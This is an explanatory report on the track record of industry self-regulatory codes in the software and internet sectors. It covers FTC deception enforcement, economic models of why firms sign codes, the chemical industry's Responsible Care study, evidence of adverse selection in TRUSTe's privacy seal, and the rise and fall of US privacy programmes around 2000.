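# The Track Record of Industry Self-Regulatory Codes in Software and Internet Sectors

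## What an industry code is and how to tell whether it worked

An industry code of conduct is a published set of commitments that firms agree to follow. Since the late 1990s, software and internet companies have written or signed codes on how they handle personal data, target advertising, police content and respond to reports of security flaws, often while a legislature or regulator was considering binding rules on the same subject. The arguments for and against these codes have stayed much the same throughout. *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) sets out both sides for privacy. Proponents hold that an industry knows its own technology, can move faster than a legislature and will more readily follow rules it helped to write. Critics see the codes as a way to avert or at least delay regulation. People have found ways to check which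 description fits a particular code.

A signatory is a firm that has publicly agreed to a code. The code is often written by a trade body, an association that represents an industry's firms and is funded by them. Under self-regulation, the firms or their trade body write and apply the rules. Under co-regulation, a public authority approves the code, supervises it or can enforce it.

A sanction is a penalty for breaking the code. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of 23 schemes in consumer markets, lists the usual ones: naming the firm in public, taking away its right to display a logo, fining it, suspending or expelling it, and referring it to a regulator. These vary greatly in severity. A firm that could lose its operating licence will take the code seriously, but a firm expelled from a scheme that few customers have heard of may lose nothing. A trade body can also punish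 only its own members. From 1985 the US Direct Marketing Association kept a list of people who did not want sales calls, but it could not penalise a telemarketer that ignored the list and had never joined the association.

### From a private promise to an enforced code

The OECD places co-regulation on a continuum between self-regulation and government regulation, and most codes fall somewhere on it. At the self-regulation end, a single company publishes principles about its own conduct and nobody outside the company checks them. In a paper on AI self-regulation in India, Amlan Mohanty puts corporate "responsible AI" principles here. A little further along, a trade body writes one code for many firms and hears complaints itself.

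The OECD classifies the state's involvement in self-regulation on a five-part scale borrowed from the researchers Bartle and Vass. Self-regulation is "tacit" when the state gives little open support but still has influence, and "facilitated" when the state openly supports the scheme without backing it by statute. It is "devolved" when the law gives powers to the self-regulatory body, and "delegated" when a public authority hands that body some of its own legal duties. In the "co-operative" form, regulator and industry run statutory regulation together. Industry and state roles can be mixed, as in Australian telecoms, where the industry association leads the drafting of codes but the communications regulator will register a code only after consultation with consumer representatives, the competition authority and others.

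People disagree about what counts as self-regulation. Under Mohanty's narrow definition, firms must be free to stay out, the code must create no obligations that a court could enforce, and penalties can go no further than measures such as expulsion. The OECD's broader definition allows that the law may sometimes require firms to take part. The choice of definition can decide whether self-regulation is judged weak or strong, because including codes backed by statute makes it look much stronger.

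The codes in this field cover four main areas. Privacy codes govern what firms collect and what they tell people about it. Advertising codes cover the truth of adverts and, online, the tracking used to target them. Content codes govern what platforms remove or leave up, and include age ratings for video games. In security disclosure, unlike the other three areas, each company usually publishes its own instructions for reporting flaws, often modelled on an international standard.

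Who holds the pen varies by country:

- In the United States it is mostly industry groups, such as the Network Advertising Initiative for online advertising and the Entertainment Software Rating Board for games. Government has sponsored some schemes too, and Gellman and Dixon (2011), in *Many Failures*, sort the early US privacy programmes by whether industry, government or a mixture of groups stood behind them.
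- In the European Union, national advertising bodies apply their own codes and a European alliance co-ordinates them. On hate speech and disinformation the European Commission brought the large platforms together, and the platforms signed.
- In the United Kingdom the advertising industry writes the main advertising code. Trade bodies in other sectors can submit theirs to an approval scheme, which the Office of Fair Trading ran until 2013 and the Trading Standards Institute then took over.
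- In India, industry bodies publish codes for advertisers and online services, and Mohanty reports that a government-convened expert committee has recommended voluntary commitments for AI.

### What US law does with a broken promise

In the United States, even a purely private promise can gain some legal force once a firm makes it publicly. The main tool of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A company may have no duty to join a privacy code, but if it tells customers that it follows one and then does not, that false claim can be a deceptive practice.

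The agency's overview of its powers, FTC (2025), still takes its definition of deception from a policy statement more than forty years old, FTC (1983). Under that statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and if it is material, which means likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does about a product.

Parts of the statement suit a case about a broken code fairly well. The FTC need not show that anyone was actually deceived, it presumes that express claims are material, and it lists failure to perform promised services among the practices found deceptive in past cases. But it generally will not pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. The FTC could therefore test a claim like "we delete your location data after 30 days" against the company's servers, but it probably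 could not test "we put safety first."

In 2012 the FTC explicitly applied this reasoning to codes. When it announced its report on consumer privacy, it said it would consider adherence to strong privacy codes in its enforcement work and could take action against companies that did not honour codes they had signed up for. According to the report, the FTC had already sued dozens of companies for breaking privacy and security promises.

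An FTC case against Google that August involved both an industry code and an earlier FTC order. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would keep its advertising cookies off their computers. It had also said that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, whose code requires members to disclose how they collect and use data. The FTC charged that Google had placed the cookies anyway, in many cases by getting round Safari's block, and Google agreed to pay $22.5 million without admitting liability. The penalty was for violating a 2011 order that had settled charges over Google's social network Buzz, not directly for breaching the code. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the charge about the industry code rested on Google's undertaking in the Buzz settlement not to misrepresent its compliance with any private privacy programme.

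That two-step route is typical. A company that settles a complaint consents to an order, again without having to admit anything, and becomes liable for a civil penalty if it later violates the order (FTC, 2025). A first broken promise therefore tends to bring an order rather than a fine, unless the conduct also breaks a rule or statute that carries its own penalties.

The larger limit is that in these cases the FTC polices whether a company's claim about following a code is true, not whether the code is good. It has no deception case against a company that honestly follows a weak code, or against one that never signed. A company's lawyers might well conclude that it is safest to promise something vague.

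How far the power reaches is also less clear when a firm makes its promise to a government instead of to its customers, since materiality depends on what consumers would do. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, an October 2026 opinion piece for an association of privacy professionals, that the FTC can enforce commitments like those that leading AI developers had just made at the White House. Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that news of an FTC investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic came one day after the signing. But the investigation reportedly concerns safety incidents and possible harm to consumers, not a breach of the new commitments, so it does not yet test Zweifel-Keegan's view.

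### Four questions, and an industry of 100 firms

A code can exist, carry famous signatures and have sanctions on paper, and still change nothing. The usual name for a code that firms adopt and publicise without altering what they do is window dressing. Four questions help to tell it from the real thing:

1. How much of the industry does the code cover?
2. Do the signatories comply?
3. Would they have done the same anyway?
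4. Are users better off?

Coverage depends on whether one counts firms or users, since five large platforms may be a tiny fraction of the firms in a market but serve nearly all of its users. The OECD argues that the more serious the potential damage to consumers, the more a scheme needs high coverage and high compliance. Firms that stay outside bear none of the cost of the code but still benefit if the code leads the government not to legislate.

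The compliance rate is the share of checked cases in which a firm did what the code requires. It means little without the code's text, because the drafters may have weakened the requirements until everyone could sign, and firms can easily comply in full with a code that requires almost nothing.

The counterfactual, what firms would have done without the code, is the hardest of the four to establish because nobody can observe it. Whether users are better off is a separate question. A code might have led every signatory to post a privacy notice, but users might be no better off if they never read it.

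The answers can differ widely. Suppose an industry has 100 firms and a code that forbids them to sell customers' location data. Forty firms sign. Inspectors check all 40 and find that 30 comply, but 25 of those 30 were not selling the data before the code existed.

The trade body can truthfully announce that 75% of signatories comply, and the code covers 40% of the industry. But only five firms have changed what they do, which is 5% of the industry and one in eight signatories. The other 25 compliant firms already met the code's terms before they signed. An American regulator could bring deception cases against the ten signatories that still sell the data, because they promised not to, but the 60 firms that never signed made no such promise.

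Comparing signatories with outsiders doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that 15 of the 60 outsiders, or 25%, also refrain from selling the data. Since 25 of the 40 signatories, or 62.5%, already refrained before signing, their rate rose by only 12.5 percentage points to reach 75%. Somebody who compared only the 75% with the 25% might credit the code with the whole 50-point gap, though most of it existed before anyone signed. Firms may join a code to win customers' confidence or to head off regulation, and those reasons can make signatories different from other firms from the start.

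Even the figure of five assumes that every firm would have carried on as before without the code. If a law against selling location data was coming, some of the five might have stopped anyway, and the code deserves less credit. It deserves more if the price of such data was rising, because the code may have kept some of the 25 honest firms from starting to sell. The effect on users also depends on the size of the firms. If the five include the country's largest data seller, the change would be large for users even though few firms stopped selling.

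Many assessments of codes examine whether the scheme is well designed rather than whether it worked. In 2000 the UK's National Consumer Council published a 15-point checklist for a credible self-regulatory scheme, which Gellman and Dixon reprint. Its criteria include independent members on the governing body (up to 75% or more, if possible), commercially damaging sanctions, published performance indicators and adequate funding. A scheme that lacks most of these features is unlikely to achieve much, but one could meet all 15 criteria and still have recruited only firms that were already behaving well. The OECD has a similar list of factors that favour success. The 23 case studies behind it came from governments, businesses and other interested parties, mostly without independent evaluation, and they leave out schemes that had largely failed. Without failures for comparison, one cannot tell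 whether those factors caused the successes.

Membership lists and market shares show how much of an industry a code covers. Outsiders can measure compliance through website audits, undercover purchases and test complaints, whereas in companies' own reports the signatory chooses what to count. Complaint records show whether anyone ever imposes a sanction, but they cannot give a compliance rate because nobody knows how many breaches went unreported. The best evidence of what would have happened without the code is a count from before and after it, preferably covering non-signatories too. Case histories help by showing whether firms' conduct changed after the code or after the threat of a law, and theory can suggest which firms are likely to sign. Judging whether users are better off requires evidence about the harm itself. The British approval scheme requires such evidence. According to the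 OECD, the body that runs an approved code must show how the code is reducing harm to consumers, use statistically valid methods where it can, and publish the results online.

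## Why firms sign codes, and what privacy seals revealed about who signs

Most of the economic theory of voluntary codes comes from work on pollution, though little of it is specific to pollution. The theory starts from the idea that firms will pay for a code if it makes a more expensive law less likely.

### What a code is worth to an industry

Suppose the feared law would cost the industry 10 units of money. If legislators have a 50% chance of passing it, and a code would cut that chance to 20%, the code is worth up to 10 × (0.50 − 0.20) = 3 units to the industry. Firms gain from any code that costs them less than that in total. If the law had only a 5% chance to begin with, even a code that eliminated that chance would be worth at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 units, so the industry will write a cheap code or none at all. The same calculation applies after firms have signed, so once a bill has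 died for other reasons, they are paying for protection they no longer need.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, put this reasoning into a formal model. Consumers in the model must spend time and money to get a law passed, and firms can deter them from trying by restraining themselves first. Consistent with the model, firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals where membership of conservation groups grew, which the researchers took as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled the bargain between a regulator and a single polluter. In their model, the two can always find an agreement that suits both, but how much the polluter cleans up depends on how likely legislation is if the talks fail. If legislation is likely enough, the clean-up can reach the level that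 is best for society, but it may not.

A serious threat of legislation ought to produce a serious code, but the industry's aim is to make a law less likely, which is not the same as reducing the harm. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how far the two can differ. They asked voters, environmental activists and government officials how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary scheme and asked again. Depending on the version, companies promised packaging with 30% or 70% recycled content, and either half the industry or all of it took part.

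Participation mattered more than the size of the promise. In simulations reported by Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when the industry did nothing, in 16% when every company made the weak promise, and in 4% when every company made the strong one. If we treat those percentages as the chance of a law that would cost the industry 10 units, the weak code saves it 5.2 units on average and the strong code 6.4. The industry would therefore choose the strong code only if the extra recycling cost less than 1.2 units. These are survey answers about packaging, and real legislators also weigh other things, but the experiment shows why an industry might put its effort into collecting signatures rather than writing demanding rules.

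### Letting other firms pay

If a code is worth 3 units to an industry of 100 equal firms, each firm gains 0.03 units whether or not it signs. A small firm's signature hardly changes the odds that a law passes, so the firm may do best to stay out and leave the others to follow the code, which economists call free-riding.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. If a firm cuts its emissions, it loses the square of the cut in dollars, so a cut of 2 units costs $4 and a cut of 4 units costs $16. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16. If the firms do not manage this voluntarily, it will impose a tax of $4 a unit, which would leave each firm with $64. The firms' profits depend on which of them takes part:

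| | Firm B takes part | Firm B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes part** | A $96, B $96 | A $84, B $100 |
| **Firm A stays out** | A $100, B $84 | A $64, B $64 |

If B takes part, A earns more by staying out ($100 against $96). But if B stays out, A earns more by making the whole cut alone than by paying the tax ($84 against $64). In the stable outcome, therefore, one firm makes the whole cut. The regulator still meets its 16-unit target, and both firms are better off than under the tax, but the cut costs $16 in lost profit when the two could have shared it for $8. With a tougher target of 12 units, a firm that acted alone would earn only $36, the same as under the tax, so the agreement may never form.

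A code can therefore work despite free-riding, at least for pollution, where a tonne that one firm removes makes up for a tonne that another emits. Free-riding is a bigger problem for privacy codes, because if a company outside the code sells a customer's location data, the members' restraint doesn't make up for the harm to that customer.

This example also assumes that firms keep their promises. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, dropped that assumption and had the members pay an independent enforcer to monitor and punish them. Because of this extra cost, agreements can form in fewer circumstances, and those that do form need more members to share it. In their model, an industry can police itself more cheaply than a government can, as is commonly claimed, only if its enforcer can detect breaches better or impose heavier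 penalties. Few trade bodies could claim to do either, and competition law often limits how far they can punish their members.

### A code that attracted the dirtier firms

The classic test of a code without sanctions comes from the American chemical industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, when the industry's reputation was falling. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Polls suggested that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little to improve its own reputation while others remained careless.

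Every member of the association had to adopt the programme. It contained more than 100 management practices but let each firm set its own pollution targets. Firms assessed their own progress once a year, and nobody outside had to verify their assessments. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

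King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested two opposing predictions. Peer pressure, new norms and shared expertise might improve members' conduct even without penalties. Or the programme might make good and bad firms look alike, so bad firms would join to hide among the good ones and then do little. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

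Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large firms and firms with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly, but that gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the evidence for no benefit is stronger than the evidence for harm.

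Meanwhile the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. Simply comparing emissions before and after the code would probably have given it too much credit, because non-members' rate of improvement picked up after 1990 while members' rate stayed about the same. King and Lenox offer an explanation more favourable to the programme, that it may have turned public scrutiny on the firms outside it. They also allow that members may have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier than they were.

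King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's programme with the nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which an earlier study had credited with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its assessments of members to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They suggest that a code may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can see what each firm is doing. The chemical industry later moved some way in this direction. Responding to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification.

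### When a seal is worth believing

Websites do not have to file a public report of what they do with people's data, so users need some other way to judge them, which a privacy seal is meant to provide. A certifier publishes requirements, and a website that applies, pays and passes may display the certifier's logo. TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, has offered its seal since about June 1997, according to JD Supra. TRUSTe's origins fit the theory of regulatory threat well. The companies that founded it preferred private certification to the privacy rules that the FTC was threatening, and in 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

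Certification by an outsider carries a conflict of interest. TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year, so it lost a fee whenever it turned an applicant away, while the harm from certifying a bad site fell on someone else. A seal that is easy to get also leads to adverse selection, in which the least trustworthy sites tend to seek it out because they most need to look respectable.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, worked out exactly when a seal deserves to raise a user's trust. Write T for a trustworthy site, U for an untrustworthy one and S for a site with the seal. Before looking for a seal, the user puts the chance that the site is trustworthy at P(T). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance after seeing the seal:

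P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / P(S)

Here P(S | T) means the probability that a site has the seal, given that it is trustworthy. Every site with a seal is either trustworthy or untrustworthy, so the denominator splits in two:

P(S) = P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | U) × P(U)

The seal is good news only if P(T | S) is greater than P(T). Put Bayes' rule into that inequality, divide both sides by P(T) and multiply both by P(S):

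P(S | T) > P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | U) × P(U)

Next, subtract P(S | T) × P(T) from both sides. Since 1 − P(T) is the same as P(U), this leaves:

P(S | T) × P(U) > P(S | U) × P(U)

Cancelling P(U) gives the condition:

P(S | T) > P(S | U)

A seal should raise trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. This is true whatever the overall share of trustworthy sites, because P(T) cancels out. If a certifier hands out seals at random, both kinds of site are equally likely to have one, and the user learns nothing from it. If untrustworthy sites are more likely to have the seal, users should trust a site less for displaying it.

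Comparing sites that have the seal with sites that don't is an equivalent test, because the share of trustworthy sites across the web is an average of the shares in those two groups. If sites with the seal are better than average, the rest must be worse.

### Who held TRUSTe's seal

To apply the test, Edelman needed to know which sites were actually trustworthy. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed each site's programs on a virtual computer, scanned for spyware, and looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he was not a disinterested judge of its quality.

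The comparison covered about half a million of the most popular sites. SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal as untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 without it (2.5%). About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, against 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, which is the reverse of the condition above. Nearly 95% of the sites with the seal were still trustworthy, but a user who relied on it was choosing from a slightly worse group than the sites without it.

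BBBOnline, run by the Better Business Bureau, had a stricter privacy seal. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' assessments of themselves. Only 3 of the 287 BBBOnline sites in the sample were untrustworthy, about 1%. Among 287 ordinary sites, about seven would be expected, but the difference is too small to be statistically significant. BBBOnline's checking is the more likely explanation for the contrast with TRUSTe. The fee cannot explain it, because BBBOnline itself charged up to $7,000 a year. The checking was slow. BBBOnline had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it stopped taking new ones before Edelman's paper came out.

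TRUSTe's early members were more trustworthy. Edelman took its old membership lists from the Internet Archive and looked up the sites' 2006 ratings. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was rated untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 2006 list is longer than the 924 sites in the main comparison, so the percentages differ.) The method assumes that a site that was bad in 2006 had always been bad, which won't be true of every site. Still, the trend fits his explanation of how a weak seal survives. Respectable founding members give the seal a good reputation, users are slow to notice when the membership changes, and less respectable sites can profit from that reputation for some years.

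The records of enforcement were thin. TRUSTe reported revoking only two certificates in its first ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints from users, and by its own published reports none led to an on-site audit, a revocation, or a required change in a member's operations, privacy statement or privacy practices. A low rate of action would be expected, since many complaints to any such body fall outside its rules and some are wrong, but a rate of zero is harder to explain.

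TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of the study in September of that year. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site that succeeded had to change something first. It argued that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy, and that it tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that, of four sites Edelman had singled out, two had left the programme, one had never held a seal and was on the list because of a database error, and the fourth was still certified and would have to submit its software to a new programme. TRUSTe added that it had publicly expelled Gratis Internet before New York's attorney general sued the company. But according to Edelman, TRUSTe had cleared Gratis Internet after complaints in 2004, and the attorney general later accused the company of selling the details of 7.2 million users.

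The objection about SiteAdvisor has some force because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what its software could do. A site could keep every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests, so the result is evidence of weak rules at least as much as of broken ones. But tests that were too harsh on every site would have raised both percentages and left no gap. The tests could have created the gap only if they were harsher on the kind of site that TRUSTe certified, for instance because complicated sites have more ways to fail. Edelman checked this by looking only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, where the association between the seal and untrustworthiness was weaker but remained statistically significant. Excluding the four disputed sites makes little difference, leaving 46 out of 920, or 5.0%. An earlier study by LaRose and Rifon, which Edelman cites, examined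 privacy itself. It compared 200 sites by hand and found that the policies of sites with seals allowed more invasive data collection.

If, as TRUSTe said, every applicant had to change something, a seal might attract bad sites and also make them somewhat better. Edelman's figures cannot rule this out. In a comment under the company's reply, Carolyn Hodge wrote on TRUSTe's behalf that Edelman's job was to weed out the bad guys, while TRUSTe's was to get companies to change. Testing whether the seal improved sites requires following them over time.

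### Whether joining changed anything

Listokin (2015), in *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security*, compared TRUSTe's paid seal with membership of the Digital Advertising Alliance, a body that several US advertising associations set up in 2009, across the 10,000 busiest websites. The alliance could be expected to do better because its members would all suffer if the government regulated their industry, which gives them a motive to set rules strict enough to prevent that. A company that sells certificates has no such stake in its customers' conduct.

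In a simple comparison, sites in both groups were more likely than others to score well on TrustGauge, an index of trustworthiness, but also more likely to have reported a data breach. Much of this was due to size, since the busiest sites join more schemes and account for most of the reported breaches. Listokin therefore matched each member with non-members of similar traffic and industry, and compared how the two had changed between 2007 and 2015.

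Membership of the advertising alliance made no clear difference. Sites that adopted TRUSTe's seal during the period became almost 5% less likely to earn a good TrustGauge rating, relative to matched sites, but sites that had held it throughout did not. Both groups of TRUSTe sites became more likely to have had a breach. So there is no evidence that the seal improved the sites that held it, and some evidence that it made them worse.

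These results support only cautious conclusions. TrustGauge gives points for things like contact details and secure billing pages, and even a careful company can have a breach. Listokin, whose research had a grant from Google, found that the privacy measures available to her barely agreed with one another, which she called discouraging. The matched groups were also small. Only 58 sites held TRUSTe's seal in both years, and only 25 counted as members of the advertising alliance in both, although she says the alliance did not exist in 2007.

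A seal can improve a site only if someone rechecks the site later. TRUSTe said on its website that it recertified every seal-holder annually, and in its 2006 reply to Edelman it called its processes "rigorous". In November 2014 the FTC charged that the company had skipped that annual review more than 1,000 times from 2006 until January 2013. The agency also charged that TRUSTe had let its customers keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. Both were deception charges, the kind the FTC also brings against firms that break a code.

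TRUSTe had well over 1,000 members to review each year, so it probably carried out most of the reviews it had promised. But the sites it missed kept displaying a seal that users had been told was current. The company settled, and the final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, barred it from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to pay $200,000. That is less than $200 for each review it skipped, while a single seal could bring in up to $7,999 a year.

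## US privacy codes since 1997: what their histories show

American companies set up several other privacy programmes in the years when TRUSTe was selling its first seals. If firms write codes mainly to head off laws, such programmes should appear when a law looks likely and wither when it doesn't. The pressure in this period came largely from the FTC, which held public workshops on online privacy and reported to Congress on it in 1998, 1999 and 2000. Gellman and Dixon pieced together what became of the leading programmes from press reports, official documents and archived websites. Six of them matter most here:

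| Programme and starting year | What it promised | Who checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group, 1997 | Limits on the sale of non-public data about individuals | Yearly reviews of members, with no results on the group's website | Closed in September 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance, 1998 | Members would post full privacy policies | Nobody at the alliance | Little sign of activity after 2001 |
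| BBBOnline privacy seal, 1998 | Privacy notices, choice, security and a complaints service | BBBOnline | Stopped taking applicants in 2007 |
| Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), 1999 | A way to opt out of targeted adverts | TRUSTe, with no sign of the promised audits | Shrank to two members by 2002 or 2003, revived around 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative, 2000 | Model practices and public education | Nobody; it mainly ran campaigns | Handed over its work in mid-2002 |
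| US-EU Safe Harbor, 2000 | European-style protection for data sent from the EU | Companies certified themselves to the US Commerce Department | The EU's top court struck it down in 2015 |

### Codes that arrived with the regulators

The starting dates fit the theory well. The Individual Reference Services Group announced its formation at an FTC workshop in June 1997, and the NAI announced its own at another in November 1999. The Online Privacy Alliance published its guidelines in June 1998, the same month the FTC told Congress that effective self-regulation had not yet taken hold. The Privacy Leadership Initiative, whose backers included IBM, Ford and AT&T, appeared in June 2000, weeks after the FTC had asked Congress for a privacy law. In March 2001 it announced a $30 million to $40 million publicity campaign.

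Some of these codes had substantive rules. The 14 members of the Individual Reference Services Group, including the credit bureaus Equifax and Experian, sold information that identifies or locates people. They agreed to supply non-public data only to companies in their trade that followed the same principles. This could extend the code beyond its signatories, because a company that did not follow the principles risked losing its suppliers. In December 1997 the FTC recommended giving the group a chance to prove itself, but noted that people still had no way to see the public records these companies held about them, and so could not find mistakes.

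The NAI's members were advertising networks, which placed adverts on many websites and recognised visitors from one site to the next using cookies, small files that a site stores in the visitor's browser. Someone who objected could ask for an opt-out cookie, which marked that browser as one not to target. But anyone who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted the opt-out, and the targeting could start again. The code bound only 12 companies at first, a fraction of the industry.

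By 1999 the Online Privacy Alliance had more than 80 member companies and trade associations, but the FTC report *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999) noted that it neither monitored nor punished them. It had more influence through TRUSTe and BBBOnline, which both built its guidelines into their own rules. BBBOnline published statistics on the complaints it handled, but it was not fully independent. In 2000 it withdrew a decision on a complaint, under pressure from the company concerned, and issued one the company preferred.

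### Counting privacy notices

The FTC's view of legislation changed over several website surveys. *Surfer Beware*, an early check of popular sites by the privacy group EPIC, found explicit privacy policies on only 17. The FTC examined more than 1,400 sites for its 1998 report. In the sample meant to represent all US commercial sites, 92% collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The agency asked Congress for a law to protect children and gave the industry more time on everything else.

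In March 1999 Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, surveyed 361 busy sites with funding from industry. According to *Protecting Privacy Online*, her published account, about 67% posted some privacy disclosure, but only 14% of those disclosures were comprehensive. A comprehensive disclosure had to give contact details and include at least one statement on each of four long-established principles: notice (telling people what the site collects and how it uses it), choice (letting them refuse further uses), access (letting them see and correct their data) and security. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse criticized this "easy grading" in *The Emperor's New Clothes* (1999), and noted that the survey's director had been open about it.

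The FTC did its own survey in early 2000. Its reports give these figures for the three years:

| Share of websites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad sample, any privacy disclosure | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Busiest sites, any privacy disclosure | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Broad sample, all four principles | – | 10% | 20% |
| Busiest sites, all four principles | – | 22% | 42% |

The increase from 14% to 66% exaggerates the progress because the two surveys sampled different kinds of sites. The FTC drew its 1998 sample from a business register, regardless of how many visitors each site had, whereas Culnan drew hers from the busiest servers. The figures for the busiest sites are a better guide, and they show a steady rise from a much higher starting point.

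In July 1999, by three votes to one, the FTC told Congress that legislation was "not appropriate at this time". Ten months later, by three votes to two, it asked for a law that would make all four principles compulsory for commercial websites. More sites were posting notices by then, but the FTC majority no longer gave much weight to notices alone. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) explained that a site was credited with a disclosure even if it said only "This is a Secure Order Form". Only 8% of sites in the broad sample displayed a privacy seal, which the majority took as a sign that nobody was enforcing the sites' promises.

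Swindle (2000), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, made the best case for leaving the industry alone. The 2000 survey applied a stricter test of the four principles than Culnan's, so the apparent doubling understated the improvement. On the most comparable measure, the share of sites addressing all four rose in one year from 10% to 25% in the broad sample and from 22% to 57% among the busiest sites. Swindle also objected that the majority ignored the costs of a law. Some small companies had reportedly stopped serving children because of the new children's privacy rules, which one lawyer expected to cost her clients $60,000 to $100,000 a year.

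The industry's claim that codes spread privacy notices faster than a law would have is believable, at least for large sites. The children's privacy law offers a rough comparison. Congress passed it in October 1998, only four months after the FTC asked for it, but the rules did not take effect until April 2000. In roughly the same period, the remaining holdouts among the busiest sites posted notices without any legal duty to do so. It is harder to say how much the codes contributed, because the FTC was openly threatening a law throughout, and in 1999 IBM, Microsoft and Disney announced that they would not advertise on sites that ignored the principles. Sites that depended on advertising therefore had reason to post a notice even if they had not signed a code.

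A site could also post a privacy notice without protecting its visitors' privacy well. In *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), Commissioner Thomas Leary warned that the mere mention of privacy might lead people to think a site protected them well. The surveys could not show whether it did, because they recorded sites' statements but not their practices.

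### After the threat faded

Congress did not pass the law. In October 2001 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation" and instead promised 50% more resources for privacy work, much of it enforcing existing laws. By then the Online Privacy Alliance had become inactive and the Individual Reference Services Group had just closed. Within two years the Privacy Leadership Initiative had ended and the NAI had lost most of its members.

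The Individual Reference Services Group's lawyer said that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 law on financial privacy, now regulated the information in question. Gellman and Dixon call this explanation deceptive, since the group's members were not financial institutions and the law was already almost two years old. That may be a little harsh, because the Act also restricts what other companies can do with data they receive from a bank. But they cite reports from the time that members no longer wanted to pay for an expensive programme once they had stopped feeling threatened.

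Gellman and Dixon conclude that the programmes of the whole period were "effectively a Potemkin Village of privacy protection", impressive in appearance but abandoned once regulators stopped paying attention. The evidence is weaker than that description implies. Gellman and Dixon chose the leading programmes, left out TRUSTe and had no comparison group. The dot-com crash closed many internet companies in the same years, so an association of advertising networks might have shrunk regardless of what the FTC did. BBBOnline doesn't fit the pattern, because it kept taking applicants for about six years after the threat of regulation receded and stopped in 2007, the year the FTC took up online advertising again. Gellman and Dixon suspect that companies lacked interest, but Edelman reported a backlog of applicants, which suggests that thorough checking may have limited the programme's growth.

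They also count the disappearance of a programme as a failure. This makes sense for a body that is supposed to monitor its members, because the monitoring stops when it closes, but less sense for a publicity campaign, which might close because it has done its job. The Privacy Leadership Initiative (2002) claimed something close to that in March 2002, citing a new survey by the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank. According to ClickZ's *Study* (2002), the share of the 100 most popular sites that collected personal information had fallen from 96% to 84% since the FTC's survey, and the share that let outside companies place tracking cookies from 78% to 48%.

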